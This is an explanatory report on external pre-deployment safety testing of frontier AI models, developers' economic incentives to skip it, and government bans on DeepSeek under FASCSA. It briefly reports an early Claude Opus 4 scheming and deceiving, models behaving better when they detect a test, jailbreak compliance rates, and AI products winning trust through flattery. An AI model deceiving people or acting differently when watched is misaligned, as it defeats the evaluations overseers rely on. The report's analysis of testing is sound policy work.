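# Market and Government Penalties for AI Developers That Avoid External Safety Testing

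## External safety testing and the developers that do without it

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the current limit of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Elon Musk's xAI. In external pre-deployment testing, outsiders run safety tests on a new model before its developer releases it. This testing is largely voluntary, because the testers mostly work under agreements that developers choose to sign. Abstention means releasing a model with little or no such testing.

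A developer that goes without external safety testing might lose government business or customers, pay more for capital, or be fined. Whether it does depends largely on whether anyone can tell that it skipped testing. Often nobody can, because developers and testers publish so little about which models went through which tests.

### How an outside test works

Outside testers need a near-final version of the model before its public release, usually with weaker safeguards than the version customers will get. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from the US standards institute NIST, says that developers frequently give the US government's testers models with the safeguards reduced or removed. A finished chatbot will refuse to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, and that refusal doesn't show a tester what the model could explain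 to someone who got around it. Testers therefore want to measure both what the model can do with its safeguards off and how well the safeguards hold when they are on.

Developers split their own tests the same way. They describe a model's training, tests and limits in a document called a model card or system card. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) reports in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) that the model without safeguards reproduced 79.7% of the software attacks in a benchmark called CyberGym. In a separate in-house test with the safeguards on, Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of risky requests.

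Most tests look for a few large dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; skill at cyberattacks; and loss of control, meaning that the model deceives its users or acts against its developer's wishes. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) adds harmful manipulation of people.

A chemistry benchmark called DualChem shows what external testing can involve. The data company Scale AI built it with the government's testers, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 expert-written questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. The benchmark is meant to measure "uplift", or how much a model helps a novice beyond what he already knows. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. They mostly answered even when they had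 recognized a question as possibly dangerous. Scale keeps the questions private because models learn widely circulated tests and then score better than they should. This is a decent argument for outside testing in general, since a developer that checks itself against public benchmarks can't be sure that the answers weren't in its training data.

Testers send their report to the developer first. Government testers also share what they find with other agencies. The public usually sees only what the developer includes in its system card or what the tester may publish separately. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it disclosed in the system card that an outside tester, Apollo Research, had advised against releasing an early version of the model because it schemed and deceived too readily. Apollo had no power to block a release. Anthropic trained the model further and released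 a later version.

### The testing bodies

In the United States, the main government tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with it since August 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported that CAISI had renegotiated the two earlier agreements to suit the Trump administration's priorities. By then, according to NIST, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some testing can take place in classified settings.

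CAISI is small and unsettled. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lasted days in April 2026, and his successor lasted a few months. The center has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its agreements date from its time as CAISI and most people still use the older name. It has also stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that officials finalized the White House's voluntary testing framework that month but had not released it.

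The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which gets models before release under voluntary agreements with the major developers. Its access also depends on the US government. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. In September 2026, UK AISI wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organization outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 model. By October, according to a minister, the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. So if a model is released without British testing, that may not have been the developer's choice.

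Private evaluators do much of the remaining testing. METR, a nonprofit in California, measures how long and difficult a task an AI agent can finish on its own. This matters because a model that can't work alone for long can't do much harm alone. Apollo Research, founded in London, looks for deception, including models that behave better when they suspect they are being tested. This is a problem for every tester, and xAI (2025) acknowledges in its safety framework that a system that recognizes a test may change its behavior. Specialist groups such as SecureBio, which works on biological risks, help write the test questions.

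### What testing costs a developer

Money is probably the smallest burden that external testing places on developers. CAISI's entire budget is very small compared with what a company that trains frontier models spends. Its agreements with developers cover access, and there is no sign that developers pay a fee.

Delay is a greater burden for developers, because competitors can release models while outsiders examine one that is finished or nearly finished. Developers have responded by shortening the testing period. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its newest models, compared with about six months for GPT-4. A shorter test delays release less, but it also gives everyone else less information, and a very short one starts to look like no external testing.

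External testing also takes staff time. Engineers have to set up access, prepare a version of the model without safeguards, answer the testers' questions, and then fix the problems the testers find or explain why they won't. The engineers who can do this are often the ones who would otherwise be finishing the product.

External testing also puts a developer's secrets at risk. Outsiders handle an unreleased product with its protections off, which could lead to a leak, a theft or an embarrassing finding. xAI reserves the right to redact what it publishes to protect public safety, national security and its intellectual property, and says it may give unredacted versions to vetted outside testers or government agencies. A developer that avoids external testing keeps all of this to itself. The benefit is immediate and certain, while any harm to the developer comes later, if at all.

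### Degrees of abstention

Some developers release models with almost no information about tests of any kind. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, Fortune). The company said that it had run internal evaluations but gave no details. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated August 20, weeks after the release.

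Internal tests alone are a step up from that. The developer tests its own model and publishes the results, which may be honest, but it also chooses the questions and sets the pass mark. xAI will deploy a system if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden questions on a biology and chemistry test that the company built with SecureBio. For honesty, xAI requires a model to lie less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that pressures it to lie. Grok 4.6 lied only 1.9% of the time on xAI's modified version of the benchmark, but it's hard to imagine an outside tester proposing such a high limit. SpaceXAI also corrected several results in the Grok 4.6 card five days after the release, including those for MASK and self-harm. It was right to correct them, but customers already had the model by then.

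Other models get an outside test only after release. CAISI tested models this way from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. In September 2025, CAISI reported that under a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Testing after release can warn buyers and improve the next model, but it can't do much about copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

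The distinction between testing before and after deployment is also becoming less clear. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reported in November that Musk planned a "soft rollout" of Grok 4.8 to some users, with no date set for general release. A test done after such a rollout but before the official launch could still be called pre-deployment testing, even though some users would already have the model.

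Finally, an outside test may take place but stay private. SpaceXAI writes that it gave "third-party evaluators" an unrestricted version of Grok 4.6 and that they corroborated its own findings on cyber capabilities, but it doesn't name them there or publish a report of theirs. Strictly speaking, such a developer hasn't avoided external testing. But buyers and legislators have only its word for that, so it can look much like a developer that had no outside testing done.

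### What xAI and DeepSeek say about their own testing

On its *Trust & Safety* page, xAI promises detailed model cards for each of its frontier models and safety evaluations from pre-training through deployment. Its framework cites independent assessments that found its models less capable than a human professional at offensive hacking. It also credits SecureBio, NIST, the research organization RAND and a biology consortium with helping to identify the steps toward a biological or chemical weapon that its filters should block. xAI treats the public as testers too, and says that monitoring how people use Grok on the social network X speeds up its discovery of risks, which may well be true, although this monitoring happens only after release.

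In the Grok 4.6 card, SpaceXAI thanks 14 evaluation partners by name. Nearly all of them measured the model's skill at coding, engineering, legal work or office tasks, which is what customers pay for. The company credits only one safety result in the card to a named partner, Scale AI's test of refusals on radiological and nuclear questions. For Grok 4.7, released in September 2026, SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) claims an entirely new set of safeguards and the best resistance to misuse of any model the company has tested, but it names no outside safety tester.

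DeepSeek has described its safety work mainly in research papers. In the paper on its R1 model that *Nature* published in September 2025, the company's researchers rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024, and better with DeepSeek's filtering system added. Those were DeepSeek's own evaluations, and people who download the model don't get the filters unless they build them. But since August 2023, Chinese regulators have required companies to file a security assessment before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public, so a Chinese model may have passed an official check that foreigners never see. Much of that check concerns political content, and it doesn't replace a test of weapons knowledge.

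### Who gets tested

The table shows the public record. An agreement with CAISI is evidence of access, but doesn't prove that CAISI tested any particular model. A blank entry may only mean that nobody disclosed a test.

| Developer | Outside testing on record | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | CAISI agreement since August 2024 (MeriTalk); system cards of 2024 and 2025 name METR and Apollo | Which recent models CAISI tested, and what it found |
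| Anthropic | CAISI agreement since August 2024; Apollo tested an early Claude Opus 4 in 2025 | What US testers found in Mythos 5.1, which British testers had not received as of September 2026 |
| Google | CAISI agreement since May 2026 (NIST); UK AISI was testing Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 (The Indian Express) | Whether the British tests began before release |
| xAI | CAISI agreement since May 2026; unnamed evaluators checked Grok 4.6 for cyber capabilities (SpaceXAI) | Who they were and what they wrote; whether CAISI has tested any Grok model |
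| Meta | Not among the five companies in the CAISI announcements up to May 2026; Meta said in April 2026 that Apollo had tested its new model shortly before launch | Any government test |
| DeepSeek | CAISI tested its models after release, in 2025 | Any test before release, including by Chinese authorities |
| Moonshot AI and Z.ai (China) | Not among the five; both release open-weight models, which outsiders can test afterwards | Any test before release, including by Chinese authorities |

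The American companies differ more in how much they disclose about outside testing than in whether they have allowed it. xAI has published little evidence of outside safety testing, but after May 2026 it would be wrong to say without qualification that it avoids such testing. That description fits DeepSeek better, though its silence about outside tests before release doesn't prove there were none.

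### Penalties, avoidable and otherwise

A penalty is any loss or burden that a government, a customer, an investor or the public imposes on a developer. It is avoidable if accepting external tests would have prevented it or made it less likely. For example, if a bakery loses its contract to supply school lunches because it refused a hygiene inspection, the penalty was avoidable. If it loses the contract because the town decides to buy only from local firms, the penalty was not avoidable, since an inspection would not have saved the contract.

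A penalty gives a developer a reason to accept external testing only if testing could help it avoid the penalty. DeepSeek is banned from many government systems, but a government that worries about where the company keeps its data, or which state it answers to, won't necessarily lift its ban because the model did well in safety tests. In many other cases, it will be unclear whether testing would have helped. When a chatbot causes a scandal, an external tester might have caught the fault beforehand, or might have missed it while testing something else, such as the model's knowledge of virology.

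## When a penalty changes a developer's decision

A developer deciding whether to let outsiders test a model can compare what the testing would cost with what it might lose by skipping it. It abstains when

C > Σ (pN − pT) × L

C is the cost of testing. L is the size of one possible loss, such as a cancelled contract. pN is the probability of that loss without external testing, and pT is the probability with it. Σ means to sum (pN − pT) × L over all the penalties.

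C covers the delay, the staff time and the risk to the company's secrets. Every term on the right-hand side is the developer's own guess about the future, so a company that wrongly believes no customer will ask about testing will abstain from testing even if many would ask.

pN is usually well below 1, since somebody has to find out that no tests took place, mind about it, and then do something. If a buyer has a 20% chance of finding out and then a 50% chance of walking away, pN is only 10%. With so little on the public record, the chance of finding out may be very low.

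Subtracting pT leaves only the part of a penalty that testing can avoid. Suppose a foreign developer has a 90% chance of losing $1bn of government business because of the country it comes from, whatever its test results. Then pN and pT are both 0.9, so their difference is zero and the loss adds nothing to the right-hand side, however large it is.

The difference can even be negative. If outside testers find something alarming and it becomes public, the developer may lose business it would have kept by not testing. A developer that expects bad results therefore has an extra reason to avoid testing, even though its model most needs it.

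### An example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented. A developer has a new model that will bring in $1bn a year. External testing would delay the release by two weeks, which would cost about $38m in revenue, and the staff who work with the testers would cost another $5m. The total cost of testing, C, is therefore about $43m.

The developer faces two possible penalties. It has a $200m government contract, and abstaining from external testing raises the chance of losing it by 2 percentage points. It also has $500m of business with other customers, and abstaining raises the chance of losing that by 5 points. The table shows the calculation before and after the government adopts a purchasing rule that favors tested models.

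| Possible loss | Size | Added risk, no rule | Expected loss, no rule | Added risk, with rule | Expected loss, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government contract | $200m | 2 points | $4m | 50 points | $100m |
| Other customers | $500m | 5 points | $25m | 5 points | $25m |
| Total | | | $29m | | $125m |

Without the rule, the developer does not test, because testing would cost it $43m and avoiding testing would cost it $29m. With the rule, avoiding testing would cost $125m, so the developer tests. The rule adds 50 percentage points of risk rather than 100 because officials may grant exceptions or fail to enforce it.

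A weaker rule would have been enough. Customers already account for $25m of the penalty, so the contract has to add only $18m, and a 9-percentage-point increase in the risk to the $200m contract would do that. If a shorter test cut the delay to one week, testing would cost about $24m in total, less than the $25m penalty from customers, and the developer would accept it without any rule.

The $38m is the least certain number. If customers wait two weeks and then buy, the developer postpones most of that revenue rather than losing it. If a rival releases first and keeps those customers for years, the delay costs far more than $38m. Developers probably worry about losing customers this way, and outsiders can't easily tell whether that worry is justified.

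The example also depends on the developer having a government contract. A company with no government business would face only the $25m penalty from its customers, with or without the rule, so it would still abstain from testing.

### Likely penalties and large ones

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, applied the same kind of reasoning to crime. He assumed that a person commits an offense if the expected benefit to him exceeds what he could get by using his time and resources elsewhere. On this view, criminals differ from other people in their costs and benefits, not in their basic motives.

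Becker writes the expected benefit of an offense as p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y), where p is the probability of conviction, Y is the offender's gain, f is the punishment converted into money, and U is the satisfaction the offender gets from a given amount of money. Raising either p or f makes the offense less attractive. Skipping external tests is mostly legal, so the comparison is loose, but the developer's decision has a similar structure. The main difference is that Becker's potential offender can avoid the punishment by not offending, so Becker's formula doesn't need a term like pT.

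Doubling the probability of a loss has the same effect in the inequality above as doubling its size, because the inequality assumes the developer is indifferent to risk. A 50% chance of losing $10m and a 5% chance of losing $100m both come to $5m on average. A cautious company will fear the 5% chance more, since losing $100m might bankrupt it, and a company that likes risk will fear it less. Becker observed that judges and other people with experience of the courts tend to think the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, and pointed out that if they are right, offenders must like risk. The studies of seven felonies that he cites mostly fit the judges' view.

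No one knows whether AI developers like risk. A young company spending its investors' money in the hope of an enormous payoff may well act as though it does, and once a loss is big enough to bankrupt the company, making it bigger adds no deterrence. For such a company, a modest but reliable penalty for avoiding external testing would probably deter more than a huge one that rarely occurs.

Becker also counted the losses that punishment causes society. A fine causes almost no net loss beyond the expense of collecting it, because the money only changes hands, while prison harms the prisoner and costs taxpayers money. Similarly, a government that fines an AI developer gets the money, but a government that refuses to buy a good model has to do without it. Officials may therefore hesitate to enforce a purchasing ban, and a developer that expects them to hesitate will use a lower pN.

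### Why silence ought to look like bad news

The 5 points of customer risk in the example depended on customers choosing to punish the developer, since no rule required them to. According to a well-known argument in economics, customers will do this, and companies with anything good to report will therefore report it voluntarily.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller who knows how many apples are in each of his boxes. Buyers know only that each box holds between 0 and 100. The seller can label a box with its number of apples or leave it blank, but he can't lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards and hold him to the label.

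If he leaves the box blank, a buyer can reason that there are probably no apples inside, because a seller with three could have written "at least three" and charged more. If he writes "at least six", the buyer can conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". Whatever the label, the buyer assumes the lowest number consistent with it. The seller can predict this, so his best choice is to write the true number, unless the box is empty, in which case he loses nothing by leaving it blank.

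Economists call this process unraveling, because each seller who says how many apples he has lowers buyers' expectations of the boxes whose sellers stay silent. It also works from the top. The seller with 100 apples says so because he doesn't want buyers to take his box for an average one. The best remaining box then holds 99, and its seller has the same reason to speak, and so on down.

The result is not very surprising when many sellers compete. Grossman's more striking claim is that it also holds for a monopolist who sells to each customer only once, a case he chose because it gives a seller the most reason to mislead. If his argument is right, a law against lying is enough to make companies reveal the truth, and a law requiring disclosure would add little.

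Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion with a salesman who holds several pieces of data about his product and can report or conceal each one, but can't misreport any. Because the salesman can always disclose everything, he never chooses a report that leaves the buyer with a worse impression than the full truth would. A buyer who understands the salesman's motives is right on average, so if no report leaves a worse impression than the truth, none can leave a better one either. The buyer therefore ends up with the same impression as under full disclosure, and treats anything the salesman leaves out with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism."

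Applied to AI, the argument predicts that developers with safe models will arrange outside tests and publish the results, that buyers will assume the worst about everyone else, and that voluntary testing will look after itself. It needs several things to be true:

- The seller knows how good the product is.
- Buyers can check what the seller tells them, so lying doesn't pay.
- Telling them costs next to nothing.
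- Buyers know that the seller has the information, and can tell when he is holding some back.
- Buyers care about the quality in question, and assume the worst when they hear nothing.

Grossman and Milgrom both recognized that their results depend on these assumptions. Grossman shows that when proving quality costs more than the difference in value between the best and worst products, buyers treat all sellers alike. Sellers of good products then cannot stand out unless they offer something else, such as a warranty. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The salesman then reports the most favorable items and leaves out the rest.

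### Do people read silence that way?

Jin, Luca and Martin tested the last assumption in a laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). In each pair of participants, a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a receiver or say nothing, but couldn't lie about it. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for an accurate guess, and senders earned more when the guess was high.

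The theory predicts that senders with a 5 will reveal it, then senders with a 4, and so on, until only a 1 is worth hiding. A receiver who sees no number should therefore guess 1, while one who infers nothing from silence would guess 3, the average of the numbers 1 to 5.

The experiment confirmed half of this. Senders disclosed favorable numbers but withheld unfavorable ones, and many receivers were not skeptical enough when a sender disclosed nothing. The researchers also asked both sides what they believed. Senders who expected receivers to guess generously were more likely to stay silent. On average the senders' expectations were accurate, so their silence wasn't a mistake.

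The receivers were not suspicious enough of silence when they got no repeated feedback. People who keep learning what was behind the silence may become more suspicious. Buyers of AI models get very little such feedback, because the dangers that outside testers look for are rare and someone else usually suffers the harm. But large buyers employ people whose job is to be suspicious, and they can ask the seller for the test results, so the experiment is better evidence about ordinary users than about a bank or a ministry.

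### Where the argument fails for AI models

Even perfectly suspicious buyers wouldn't be enough, because several of the other conditions fail too.

The seller in Grossman's example has counted his apples, but a developer that skipped testing its model for weapons knowledge may not know what the test would have found. In that case, it isn't hiding a result. A buyer might still ask why it chose not to find out, but one innocent reason is that testing is slow and expensive.

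The expense of testing violates the third condition. Writing a number on a box costs almost nothing, but external testing in the invented example cost $43m, and a developer with an excellent model might reasonably decline to pay that. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) generalizes the problem by treating the various obstacles to disclosure as a single cost that varies between sellers and that only the seller knows. A buyer then can't tell whether a silent seller has something to hide or just found disclosure too expensive.

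Buyers also often can't tell which developers had a model tested. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* examines a closely related case, in which the seller has the product tested but the test is occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces a good result but says nothing about a bad one, so buyers can't distinguish a bad result from an inconclusive one. In the paper's words, silence "could be taken at face value", and buyers take the bad product for a slightly better one.

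The penalty for staying silent can depend heavily on how many developers test, as another example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that half of all models are safe and that developers with good results always publish them. If every developer tests, a silent one certainly has an unsafe model. If one developer in five hasn't tested, a silent developer's model has a 17% chance of being safe. If four in five haven't, the chance is 44%, close to the 50% a buyer would have assumed anyway. So when hardly anyone tests, buyers have little reason to penalize a developer that abstains. The first few developers to accept testing barely change this, but buyers will assume that the last few to refuse it very probably have unsafe models.

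Safety test results are hard to check because a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) uses game theory to study this problem and argues that in a well-designed evaluation, the model can't tell the test from real use. Until testers can be confident that the model can't tell, a good result is weaker evidence of safety. It is also worth less to the developer that paid for the test, since careful buyers will discount it.

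Buyers may also not value safety the way they value getting more apples. A law firm choosing a chatbot wants one that reads contracts well, and it gains almost nothing from a model that refuses to help a stranger make a nerve agent. If the danger falls on people outside the sale, the buyer has little reason to pay extra for safety or to think much about a developer's silence about testing. This seems to be the most serious of the five failures, because better information wouldn't fix it. It applies less to faults that hurt buyers directly, such as leaking their data or lying to them.

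Buyers who do care about safety may accept the appearance of it. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that when many similar products compete, AI companies can attract more use through flattery and cues of trustworthiness than by giving users information they can verify. The paper doesn't establish how large this effect is in practice. Still, a company that can win trust with a confident tone and a page about its values has less reason to pay for an outside test.

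The warranties Grossman describes could avoid some of these problems. Buyers don't need to understand a car's engine if the manufacturer pays whenever it breaks down, and a maker of bad cars can't afford to make that promise. A developer could likewise promise to compensate customers when its model fails. But a warranty protects only its holder, and the victims of a cyberattack or an engineered virus have no contract with the developer. Grossman also assumes that the customer can't affect the chance of a breakdown, but an AI model's behavior depends heavily on what its user asks for.

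Some buyers fit the theory better than others. A government agency can demand a test report, refuse to deal with a company that won't supply one, and care about harm to others. If it does, a developer that stays silent loses the contract, and no one has to draw subtle inferences from the silence. For most other buyers, the 5 points in the example were probably too high.

### Four questions to ask of each penalty

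The inequality suggests what to find out about any particular ban, fine or lost sale before treating it as a reason to test.

1. What triggers it? A penalty might follow from the lack of an outside test, from a harmful output, or from something that has no connection with safety, such as the country where the company is based. The trigger largely determines pN, along with how likely anyone is to notice and to act.
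2. How large is it? This is L, and it should be the loss to the developer after allowing for what the developer can recover. A company that loses a government contract and sells the same computing capacity to someone else has lost less than the headline value.
3. Would testing avert it? This is the difference between pN and pT. Where testing clearly wouldn't help, there is little point in measuring the loss precisely.
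4. Whom does it reach? A purchasing rule reaches only companies that sell to the government or want to. A fine reaches only companies that the regulator can make pay. A developer that gives its model away may have few customers to lose, and a foreign one may have no assets within reach, so the developers with the least outside testing can also be the hardest to penalize.

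## Government bans on DeepSeek

Governments in Europe, Asia, Australia and North America have restricted DeepSeek. Most of them acted because of where it stores its users' data and which government can demand access to it, so the bans are weak evidence that governments are penalizing the company for avoiding external safety testing.

### Who restricted DeepSeek, and how far

Italy was the first country to act against DeepSeek nationwide. On January 28, 2025, its data protection authority asked the company what personal data it collected, where it stored the data and whether it trained its models on them. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority found this answer completely insufficient, and on January 30 it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data.

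Most of the governments that followed only told their own employees to stop using DeepSeek. Taiwan's order of January 31 was the broadest, covering all government entities and critical infrastructure, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Digital Affairs adopted order blocking use of DeepSeek products*. Australia ordered DeepSeek off federal government systems on February 4. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that South Korea's foreign, trade and defense ministries blocked it on their computers the same month. The Czech government banned it from the state administration in July, after a warning from the country's cybersecurity agency.

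American agencies acted against DeepSeek one at a time. NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems* lists the Navy, NASA, the Commerce Department and the Pentagon's information technology agency, which began blocking DeepSeek on January 28, 2025. Some agencies blocked it almost by accident. In FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it's happened*, the Department of Agriculture said that its Microsoft security software had blocked DeepSeek along with other public AI sites, based on Microsoft's risk ratings. A former official said that the Treasury didn't need to mention DeepSeek because its existing supply chain rules would have kept it out.

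States also acted quickly. Governors or their officials led the response in Texas, New York and Virginia, while legislators in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills against DeepSeek and other Chinese models, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Virginia's order, the Governor of Virginia's *EO 46* (2025), was adopted on February 11 and gave state employees until February 12 to delete the app.

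| Date | Who acted | What the restriction covers |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | Pentagon, Navy, NASA, Commerce and other US agencies | Their own devices and networks |
| January 30, 2025 | Italy's data protection authority | DeepSeek's processing of personal data from users in Italy |
| January 31, 2025 | Taiwan's digital ministry | All government entities and critical infrastructure |
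| January 31 to February 11, 2025 | Texas, New York, Virginia | State devices; in Virginia also state wireless networks and contractors using state equipment |
| February 4, 2025 | Australian government | Federal government systems and devices |
| February 2025 | South Korea's foreign, trade and defense ministries | Government computers |
| February 15, 2025 | South Korea's privacy regulator | New downloads of the app, until April 28 |
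| July 2025 | Czech government | State administration |
| December 2025 | US Congress | Intelligence community systems |
| July 24, 2026 | US Department of Homeland Security | Purchases and systems of civilian agencies, including other companies' products built with DeepSeek |
| Public by early November 2026 | US War Department and Director of National Intelligence | Defense and intelligence purchases and systems |

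Only the orders from Italy and South Korea's regulator affected the general public. The Korea Times notes that even the 2026 U.S. order leaves private businesses and individuals free to use DeepSeek.

### How a FASCSA order works

The American orders of 2026 rest on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, or FASCSA. The law grew out of a 2017 directive that barred federal agencies from using software from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. FASCSA lets the government bar a supplier from federal purchases and systems because of the risk the supplier poses, without having to show that it has done any damage.

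1. A body called the Federal Acquisition Security Council, with members from several agencies, assesses the risk and recommends an order.
2. The supplier receives a notice and has 30 days to reply, as Mondaq's *Is Claude a Supply Chain Risk?* explains.
3. One of three officials decides whether to issue the order. The Secretary of Homeland Security decides for civilian agencies, the Secretary of War (formerly Defense) for the military, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies.
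4. The order can exclude, remove or do both. An exclusion order stops agencies and their contractors from buying the supplier's products, and a removal order makes agencies take out what they already have. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) lists cloud services, telecommunications equipment and any device with embedded information technology among the things an order can cover.
5. An agency that can't comply may ask for an exception. For the DeepSeek order, ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that the agency must explain why it needs one, for example because removal would disrupt a critical function, and describe how it would otherwise reduce the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) rules on each request.
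6. Contractors must look for the product too. They check a federal website, SAM.gov, for new orders at least every three months, and their subcontractors take on the same duties, according to a second alert from Mayer Brown (2026). If an order might affect a contractor, it makes a "reasonable inquiry" into what it has supplied or used. A contractor that finds a banned product must report it within three business days, so one that discovers on a Monday that a subcontractor's chatbot runs on DeepSeek has until Thursday.
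7. The supplier can challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, the DC Circuit. The Secretary of Homeland Security also has to review the DeepSeek order within a year, and every year after that.

The notice in the second step matters most for whether a supplier can avoid the penalty, because the statute requires the council to describe, where practicable, what the supplier could do to get the recommendation withdrawn. In principle, DeepSeek could have answered with an independent audit, test results, or an offer to store American data elsewhere. What the council told DeepSeek, and whether DeepSeek replied, is not public.

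FASCSA still gives a supplier more protection than the War Department's own law for excluding suppliers, which came up in the department's 2026 dispute with Anthropic. That law requires no notice, allows no reply and bars court review.

The government had used FASCSA only rarely before. The first order, against the Swiss software company Acronis, took effect on July 11, 2025, but officials didn't publish it until September 18, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025). The public entry, quoted in Mondaq's *Off the Supply Chain*, gives no reasons and refers to information the government had sent Acronis privately. Other suppliers could see that exclusion was possible but not what would lead to it.

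### The three orders against DeepSeek

The order from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is the best documented of the three. Reports disagree about its date, but July 24, 2026 is better supported than June 26. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates Secretary Markwayne Mullin's letter to June 26. EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026) reports that the order's cover lists July 24 as its original release date, and MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* also says Mullin signed it that day. The signed document is in the government's rulemaking docket as DHS-2026-0628, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026).

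The public learned of the order only on October 19, when DHS filed a notice that the Federal Register published the next day. Nagle's *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (2026) also describes it as a July order disclosed late. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes the requirement that agencies apply for exceptions "within 60 days of the issuance of this order" and points out that the notice doesn't explain how to count the 60 days. (CyberScoop describes the rule as 60 days' advance notice, which doesn't fit the quoted wording.) If the count starts on July 24, the window closed on September 22, four weeks before the order became public. The agencies presumably had the order in July, but a software company whose product contained DeepSeek had no way to ask its government customer to seek an exception before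 the deadline.

In November, the law firm Crowell & Moring compared all three orders in *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026). The War Department and the Director of National Intelligence published their orders in a spreadsheet on SAM.gov without giving reasons.

| | Homeland Security | War Department | Director of National Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Civilian agencies, except their national security and compartmented intelligence systems | Defense purchases and systems | Intelligence agencies and compartmented intelligence systems |
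| Other companies' products built with DeepSeek | Expressly included | Narrower definition of banned products | Narrower definition of banned products |
| Where published | Federal Register and SAM.gov | SAM.gov spreadsheet | SAM.gov spreadsheet |
| Reasons given | Yes | No | No |

The civilian order is the broadest, which is surprising because the agencies with the most secrets would seem to have the most reason to worry about a Chinese model hidden inside someone else's product. Perhaps the military and intelligence agencies need the clause less because they have other ways of keeping such products out.

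### Can agencies carry out the third-party clause?

DHS requires agencies to remove "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations." This clearly covers a help-desk chatbot that runs DeepSeek's model on an American company's servers. It probably also covers software that uses one of the six smaller models DeepSeek released in January 2025, which it made by training Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models on the output of its own R1 model. Read literally, the clause might also cover a payroll program if one of its programmers used a DeepSeek coding assistant, or a wholly American model whose developer borrowed a training method from a DeepSeek paper. Agencies couldn't carry out the requirement on that reading, because nobody keeps records of such uses.

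Even the narrow reading depends on suppliers knowing and disclosing what their products contain. In March 2026, users noticed that the American company Cursor had built its Composer 2 coding model on Kimi, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor acknowledged this only afterward. A federal contractor that bought such a tool in good faith could make a reasonable inquiry and still not learn that it contained a Chinese model.

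Contractors had a similar problem with the Acronis order. The National Law Review warned that they would have to guess what counts as prohibited "use" of a banned product until the council that writes federal purchasing rules clarified the term. The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) reads the duty as covering anything that a company or its subcontractors supplied to the government or used while performing a civilian contract. It isn't clear whether that includes an employee's use of DeepSeek to edit an email about the contract.

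A workable version of the clause would probably cover products that run a DeepSeek model, or a model trained directly on DeepSeek's output, when the seller knows this or could find out by asking. As DHS wrote it, the clause will mostly lead careful contractors to send questionnaires to their suppliers, while careless contractors will answer "no" without checking.

### What the governments were worried about

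Most of the governments published their reasons, and these fall into a few kinds. The table shows which kinds the better-documented restrictions relied on.
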